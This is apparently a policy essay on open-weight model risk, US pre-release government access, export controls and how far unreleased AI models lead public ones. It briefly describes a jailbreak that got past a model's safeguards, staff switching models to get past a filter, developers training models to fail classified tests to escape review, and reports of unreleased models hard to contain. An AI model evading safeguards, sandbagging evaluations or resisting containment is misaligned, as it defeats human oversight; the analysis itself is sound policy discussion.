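Any powerful tool can do harm, so the possibility of criminal use is not enough to show that a developer should withhold an open model. Marginal risk is how much open models increase harm from deliberate misuse, compared with what people could already do with closed models or existing technology such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues designed a way to assess it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps. Assessors name the threat, estimate how much of it exists without open models, and examine existing defences. They then gather evidence of the extra risk, work out how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions.

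Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. The threat being assessed is that criminals will use it to lock small medical clinics' records and demand a ransom. With existing tools, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and 40 succeed despite the clinics' defences. With the new model, 60 in 1,000 would succeed. If nothing else changes, the marginal risk is 20 extra successful attacks a year, rather than all 60.

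The companies that supply the clinics' software can use the model too. Suppose they find and repair enough flaws to bring the success rate down to 45 in 1,000, which is still 5 more successful attacks than before the release. The developer may think the model's other uses justify this harm. But a free model may also attract attackers who previously lacked the skill. If the number of attempts doubles to 2,000, then 90 succeed (2,000 × 0.045), which is 50 more than before. The developer and its critics can therefore agree about what the model can do but reach estimates of the marginal risk that differ tenfold, because they assume different numbers of attempts.

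These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk. They thought this risk was low in some cases, such as the automated search for software flaws. Models have since become much better at finding these flaws, so that result is out of date, though the method is still useful.

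How risky a release appears can also depend on what it is compared with. If an equally capable open model is already available, releasing another adds almost no risk. An American developer therefore has a good reason to publish a model once a Chinese company has published its equal, since withholding it would deprive honest users and barely hinder criminals. But if ten developers release models one after another, and each release adds 5 successful attacks a year, each developer can truthfully say that it added very little, although together they added 50. A regulator would need to measure the total increase from a fixed starting date as well as the effect of each release.

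### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Supporters of the letter argue that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have, and that open release puts such models in many more hands. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates their argument. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards blocked them because they did not identify Hugging Face as the defender. The staff then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that they contained the attack "very quickly" with it, as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

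Jernite has an interest in defending open models because Hugging Face's business is hosting them, but his example shows that filters can stop defenders as well as attackers. A trusted-access programme could have solved the problem if Hugging Face had already belonged to one, but joining during an attack is hard. Criminals could download GLM 5.2 just as easily, though, and one successful defence does not show how many attacks the same model has helped.

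Anthropic's Amodei doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers, and he is most worried about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. A defence would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines showed, whereas software companies can sometimes release a fix within days. A model capable in both fields may therefore help defenders in computer security and attackers in biology, and a single rule for "open models" cannot account for that difference.

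Amodei does not claim to know the answer in every field. He wants developers to find it by testing models before release, and says the results may show that an open model poses no extra risk, or that its developer can reduce the risk.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that AI may help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but disagrees that governments can indefinitely keep such AI from spreading. Her argument depends on the difference between the best model at any given time and a fixed level of ability.

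The best models become more expensive every year, so a government that wants to follow them can watch the few companies with enormous data centres. But a terrorist doesn't need the best model. They need one that is good enough for the attack, and the cost of building a model that good falls quickly after the first company has done it. If it costs $500 million at first and efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, as in the estimate that Stix and colleagues used, the cost falls as follows:

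| Years after the first model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million |
| 2 | about $56 million |
| 4 | about $6 million |
| 6 | about $700,000 |

The real decline could be faster, because chips also improve and distillation saves work, or slower, if the necessary data and skills are hard to obtain. Toner's conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. A government could start by watching a handful of companies, but after several years it would have to watch universities, small firms and eventually private homes.

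She illustrates this with an imaginary nuclear technology that needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and their inspections would become more intrusive while catching fewer bombs.

Toner therefore proposes that governments concentrate on the time between the first clear warning of a capability and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to help power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case a year earlier. It argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less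 feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones.

Toner still favours keeping the strongest models private for a while, because a delay makes the buffer longer. An earlier warning also makes it longer, so keeping a capability secret shortens it. Suppose a company discovers in January that its model can shut down power stations, and an open model with the same ability appears twelve months later. The power companies need eight months to repair their systems. If they hear about the danger in January, they finish in September, before the open model appears. If they hear in October, they finish the following June, after five months in which anyone could have used the open model against them. The company withholds the weights for the same length of time in both cases, but in the second the power companies can't use the first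 nine months to make repairs.

Toner acknowledges that the proposal has weaknesses. AI may improve so fast that several new dangers arrive at once. The repairs may be too hard, or someone may discover a method that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI, because she is less confident that society could adapt to a model that escaped human control. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control could therefore accept her argument about terrorists and still want to withhold the weights for much longer.

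### What remains in dispute

The two sides are closer than they appear in public. Signatories of the letter concede that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei rejects a ban and agrees that open models strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. Toner has found that many people who call for non-proliferation really want a delay of a year or two and better protection against theft. Those goals are compatible with her own view, though not with stopping the spread indefinitely.

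The open letter's signatories and Amodei disagree more sharply about who has to prove what before a release. The signatories favour evaluation and testing, but want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable if a model might help a criminal steal passwords, but if it might help start a pandemic, the demonstration would come too late. Under mandatory testing, though, a cautious regulator could keep a useful model off the market for years because of a danger that never appears.

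The value of withholding then depends mainly on how long it works. MIT Technology Review puts open models only a few months behind closed ones, a gap that the section on copying and independent development examines. A few months may be enough to repair a web browser but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine. A short delay that nobody uses to prepare preserves the developer's commercial advantage and does very little for the public. A delay of years could save many lives if vaccine makers and software companies have early access.

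No single country controls the length of the delay. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness and open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance these aims. If China restricted its best models, American companies could achieve much more by withholding theirs. Amodei thinks Beijing might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since they also threaten China.

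The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests that American laboratories release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule in return for an exemption from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to companies that want to copy the laboratories' best work. The institute believes that such models are possible but admits that the range of suitable models is narrow.

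Neither open release nor a ban on it would affect a state that secretly builds a model for its own army. Amodei considers such secret development a greater danger than open weights, and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its military and security services.

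## The case for secret government access and control

People who worry most about hostile states want their own government to test the strongest models first, use them, keep them out of foreign hands and classify much of this work. The United States has been building such an arrangement since June 2026.

### What a government can do that a company cannot

Anthropic can test whether a model can break into a web browser, but it can't test the model on the military's secret networks, which it has no access to. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps protect those networks, and because it also intercepts foreign communications, it may know which flaws foreign spies already use. If its staff get a new model a month before anyone else, they can search the networks for weaknesses with it and start repairs before an attacker has a comparable tool.

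Early government access would also help if someone stole the model. In *Under the Radar*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that if a foreign state stole a model the American government had never seen, that state would have better hacking tools than the people defending American infrastructure. Telling the government about the model would not prevent the theft, but the defenders would at least know what the model could do.

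Governments have a reason to classify the results because a public warning also informs attackers. Suppose a test shows that a new model can take over a type of switch used by 300 electricity companies, and the manufacturer needs ten weeks to fix the flaw. If the testers publish this in the first week, attackers who don't have the model will know where to look and may find the flaw with weaker tools. Telling only the manufacturer and the electricity companies lets them work on the repair without giving attackers that help. After ten weeks, though, the companies have installed the repair and most of the reason for secrecy is gone.

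Governments are also better placed than AI companies to deny a model to an adversary. A company loses money when it turns customers away, and it has no intelligence service to tell it that a small software firm is a front for a foreign army. A government can investigate the firm and make supplying it a crime.

### Proposals for a state programme

Some people want the government to help build the strongest models as well as test them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a start-up could not protect a superhuman model from Chinese intelligence and should not decide alone how to use it. He expected the government to bring the leading companies into a joint project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working at a secure site. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended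 a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It wanted the government to give AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts, so private firms would still do much of the work.

Aschenbrenner's argument about who should decide has some merit, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But voters, courts and legislators can hold a president to account only if they know what the president is doing, and classification keeps much of it from them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's fear of a head of state with exclusive control of AI applies directly to a secret government programme like this.

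Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour strict controls on dangerous AI but oppose a Manhattan Project to build it. They argue that China would not accept America gaining a permanent advantage, and might sabotage the project. The original Manhattan Project is also a poor model because no company was building atomic bombs to sell when it began. An AI project would have to take over, or cooperate with, companies that already have the researchers and the chips.

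The closest existing programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research using the Energy Department's laboratories. It is not a secret effort to build AGI.

### Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

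The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It describes the following steps:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
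2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence for AI models. The tests cover only hacking, although Amodei and others worry more about biological weapons.

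The order also gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, later called GOLD EAGLE, where companies and officials coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It directed the civilian cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The argument for early access depends heavily on this work, because a warning doesn't protect a hospital that never installs the fix.

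Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. People who attended briefings described parts of it to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

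On 5 June Trump also signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on the government's own use of AI. It gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules and close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. Officials evidently thought that many national security staff had worse models than ordinary customers. The memorandum also orders agencies to help willing companies protect their models from theft and distillation, and provides for a classified annex.

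Under NSPM-11, agencies must also make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. The military has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its equipment during a battle. But the rule also stops a company from cutting off a government that abuses the system. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship, and makes commanders responsible for obeying those limits. The privacy group EPIC called the memorandum's civil-liberties language "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

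The public lost a source of information as the security agencies gained influence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, had been testing models and publishing some of its assessments. In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to stop publishing while they implemented the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally, so the government was still warned about what the models could do.

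### The June export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export controls unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

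Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was another company's claim that it had got around Mythos's safeguards. In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that the administration had already failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

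Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not check the government's side because it had not published the order, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

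Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

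It's hard to tell whether the 18 days protected anyone. Any foreign spies using the models lost access, but so did the Americans who were using them to find flaws in their own software. The government has not said publicly which systems it hardened in the meantime. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

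Five U.S. senators (2026) warned in a letter that sudden restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension, although share prices move for many reasons. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but wanted Congress to set predictable rules.

The episode may also have made it harder for AI companies to refuse voluntary requests, since they had just seen the government force a rival's best models offline. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the White House's request, but said it did not want this to become the usual practice, according to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026). In July two people told CNBC that the White House had begun deciding who could use new frontier models,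 according to a report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that it approved releases.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models even with a close ally's testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, until American officials had tested the models and secured American systems. The Greek outlet Enikos relayed this from Politico in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Americans may gain a few weeks' head start, but they lose the chance that experienced British testers will find a danger their own staff missed.

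### Models the order does not reach

The America First Policy Institute supports the order and the export controls but thinks they have a large gap. The government's 30 days depend on a planned release to outsiders, so they may never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, for example, but its employees used it heavily. The export controls had a similar gap because they named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use those models during the suspension, but nothing in the letter stopped them from using a stronger successor.

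The order lets companies ask about models "under development", but the America First Policy Institute points out it is unclear whether the government would then get access, or at what stage. The reported preference for models that are almost ready for release makes early access less likely.

The institute, which puts undisclosed models about two months ahead of public ones, proposes three remedies. The government could interpret the existing voluntary framework to include undisclosed models. The president could instead require leading companies to give agencies access to any covered model as soon as it matches or surpasses the company's best. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best undisclosed models can do, how much computing power they use and what security weaknesses they have. These reports could be voluntary or compulsory.

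Suppose a company finishes its strongest model on 1 March and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 July:

| Policy | When the government finds out | If the company never releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Present order | 1 June, if the company volunteers the full 30 days | Possibly never |
| Voluntary framework extended to undisclosed models | 1 March, if the company volunteers | Still 1 March, if it volunteers |
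| Compulsory access | 1 March | Still 1 March |
| Compulsory monthly report | By about 1 April, without access to the model | Still by about 1 April |

Compulsory access would give defenders the most time, but it would be hard to run. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and each may be slightly better than the last. A rule that applies whenever a version matches the company's best could require the company to give the NSA a new model every week. The tests are also classified, so the government has to run them or the company needs staff with security clearance. Monthly reports would be cheaper and would create no extra copies for anyone to steal, but officials would have to trust the company's own scores.

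### A framework the public cannot read

The opposite complaint is that the government is hiding too much. The order classifies the hacking tests but does not say that the voluntary framework is classified. In August a White House official said the administration would not share material with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

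Secrecy can defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme. Companies outside the briefings may not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that know the terms can plan around them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

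In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, which ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy would entrench the largest AI companies and damage public trust (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

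Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis on 7 August, then sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to force publication (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Protect Democracy (2026) argued in its complaint that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the process and Congress might have to vote by 30 September on legal protections that GOLD EAGLE needed.

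The government refused to release the records on 30 October, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, including the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The government cited national security for both the framework and the messages, and commercial confidentiality for the messages. A court could still reject these reasons.

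Some of these reasons are better than others. Foreign spies would learn whom to attack from a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train a model to fail them and escape review. But an adversary would gain little from knowing how long a review can last, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal. The five senators asked for this kind of information in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

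The institute and the coalition could both get what they want if companies told the NSA about every undisclosed model and the government published the rules it applied to them.

### Three earlier secrets

Governments have kept technical discoveries secret before, with very different results.

**Public-key cryptography.** Traditionally, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that they could in principle do without one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes their product, which anyone can use to encode a message. Decoding the message requires the original primes, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

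GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's paper. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for less than seven years and the method for about four. It made little practical use of either, so it's hard to name anyone the secrecy protected. The inventors went without credit, and the public may have waited a few extra years for technology that now protects online payments.

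Diffie and Hellman's independent discovery of what GCHQ had kept secret suggests that a government cannot count on keeping a discovery to itself. An AI secret could last longer, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whereas Diffie and Hellman needed no data centre. But those companies are all working on the same problem and can study each other's products. GCHQ also made almost no use of its discovery, while an AI company can use a secret model every day to build the next one.

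**Differential cryptanalysis.** In 1974 IBM researchers were designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and government agencies used for decades. They found a powerful attack on ciphers, in which the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and works out the key from the differences in the results. The NSA already knew the technique. IBM designed DES to resist it and, at the NSA's request, kept the reason for the design secret.

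The technique stayed secret for about 16 years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, so it was of little practical use. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that the team had known about the technique all along. This is the best precedent for classified hardening, because the design protected millions of people against an attack they had never heard of. People who designed or used other ciphers didn't have this protection, and Biham and Shamir broke FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, much more easily.

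Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the NSA was helping them. Many suspected that it had planted a weakness in DES, and it had supported a short key that later let attackers break the cipher by trying every possible key. The NSA and IBM could repair DES quietly because it was a single cipher that nobody was using yet. A model like Mythos Preview finds flaws in thousands of products that people already use, and the government cannot fix the flaws without telling many of the companies that make the products.

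The NSA wrote EternalBlue to break into Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft didn't know about. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence. After learning that someone had stolen it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, hackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment.

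WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. Microsoft's customers had 59 days to install the patch before the attack, but many had not done so or were running versions of Windows too old to receive it at first. An earlier warning would have given them years. The secrecy helped American intelligence during those years, but it later harmed others, including hospital patients in England.

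EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer, while someone who stole a frontier model would need many expensive chips to use it widely. That makes a leaked model less convenient for a criminal, though not for a state. But a single patch protected every computer that installed it from EternalBlue, and no single patch can protect a computer from a model that can search for new flaws. Unlike EternalBlue, a government model can also be used for defense, because the NSA can report the flaws it finds with the model so that manufacturers can fix them. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for such patches, but it does not require the NSA to report the flaws it finds while testing a company's model.

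## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

The America First Policy Institute believes undisclosed models are well ahead of anything the public can use, so it wants the government to see them. This gap is called the internal lead, and people express it as time or as a difference in test scores. The evidence for it varies a lot in quality and includes measurements, companies' own statements about when they built a model, and what employees told reporters anonymously.

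### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog. The dates come from OpenAI. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then spent months on further training and safety tests, so its staff didn't have the finished model for all seven months.

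Buck and Anders also write that OpenAI kept o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when an internal OpenAI system called Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. This figure is weaker because the public knew of Q* only from press reports citing unnamed sources, and because OpenAI may have had the method for ten months but a model as good as o1 for much less time.

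The next model in the series, o3, had a shorter wait before release. OpenAI announced it publicly in December 2024 and released it four months later, as the America First Policy Institute notes.

The institute puts the lead at about two months in early 2026, without explaining where that number comes from. It attributes the lead to the weeks staff need to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it at common tasks. That work could plausibly take two months, but this doesn't confirm the estimate.

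Buck and Anders reach a similar figure by asking a different question. Buck guesses that a job inside a leading AI company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and employees he asked gave similar answers. His estimate covers everything useful for AI safety, including training methods and how companies behave under pressure. Because he already talks to people in the industry all the time, a member of the public would learn more from the job than he would. He doubts that employees now find out about models' abilities much sooner than outsiders, because competition makes companies release their models quickly. He thinks OpenAI can probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months.

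Anthropic's test scores allow a rough check on these guesses. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, its best models up to Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, and the publicly available Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 above it. The two models came out within weeks of each other, so Mythos Preview was ahead by a little under 4.8 points, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate (4.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 ≈ 4.2).

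Comparing dates gives nearly the same estimate. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public got a stronger model, Fable 5, about three and a half months later. The public had to wait longer for comparable hacking ability because Fable 5's filters sent hacking requests to an older model. A company's lead over the public can therefore be short in most subjects but much longer in hacking, the subject that worries governments most.

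### What a lead in months amounts to

Researchers often describe a model's ability by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, roughly the pace that several groups estimated in 2026. A lead of L months then multiplies the length by 2^(L/4). If the best public model can manage a ten-hour task, the leads above work out as follows:

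| Lead | Example | Factor | Task the unreleased model can manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | America First Policy Institute's estimate for early 2026 | 1.4 | 14 hours |
| 4 months | Mythos Preview over Opus 4.7, or o3 | 2 | 20 hours |
| 7 months | GPT-4, from the end of pretraining | 3.4 | 34 hours |
| 10 months | o1, counted from Q* | 5.7 | 57 hours |

These factors are only illustrative. Progress was probably slower when OpenAI was holding GPT-4, and if task length was doubling every seven months, GPT-4's lead was a factor of 2 instead of 3.4. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but Mythos Preview was a jump. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to task length. Handling tasks 1.4 times as long may make a model no more dangerous, or it may be just enough to complete an attack where the public model always fails halfway through.

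Measured task lengths are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If METR has trouble measuring public models, outsiders have little hope of inferring the abilities of unreleased ones.

### Signs of a longer lead in late 2026

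From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on unreleased models, because its investigators saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. There were at least three recent ones. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

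Model 2 had been finished for more than three months when METR published on 5 November. Its lead was not necessarily that long, because a lead depends on what everyone else can use by then as well as on how long the company has had the model. Anthropic had described Model 2 as only somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, and in September it released another model, Opus 5.5, which may have caught up.

METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's index as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking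 only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models rule out this reading.

He may be right, but the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR thought the index might have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

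*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the scores that the company uses to track pretraining. The scores are log-perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts the next fragment of unseen text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI reports that striking abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, then a further gap to the next internal model.

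This confirms that OpenAI has a better model than the ones it sells, but it's hard to convert the gap into months or abilities. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and can do far more, but their scores are nearly the same because most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining. A small gap on the graph could therefore mean a large difference in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI says it had little unseen text to test on.

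The strongest claims come from more than two dozen anonymous sources who spoke to Mills for Axios in November. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and some of these were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. None of the models had yet surpassed people in virtually every field. With so many sources, the story is unlikely to be simply false. But "far more powerful" could describe a lead of three months or a year, and employees frightened by a model have more reason to talk to a reporter than their calmer colleagues do.

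The companies did not give the missing number in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold models back even to its own detriment, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Delaying a release increases the lead over public models if staff go on using the unreleased model, while delaying training reduces it.

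Business Today also reports that some insiders would let outsiders benefit from the strongest models only through products for business, science and mathematics. That would make it harder to see how far these models are ahead of public ones, because a customer who asks such a product for a research summary learns little about what the underlying model could do with other instructions. Buck and Anders had noticed this problem with products that companies already sell, such as automated research tools.

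### Mathematics from unreleased models

Outsiders cannot check most claims about secret models. A mathematical proof is an exception, because its validity does not depend on who wrote it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. According to Pachocki, quoted in the Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and the important results started arriving after it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Since earlier models had also been given open problems, this is fairly good evidence that the new model was much better at mathematics. However, the comparison is OpenAI's own, and outsiders know only of the attempts it chose to describe.

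The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, is more famous and has been checked more thoroughly. He released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking software Lean. Lean can confirm that the steps lead to the statement at the top of the file, but people have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both points the next day, after running several independent checking programs.

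Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. He used Claude to run the process, but ordinary programs did the checking, and he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong.

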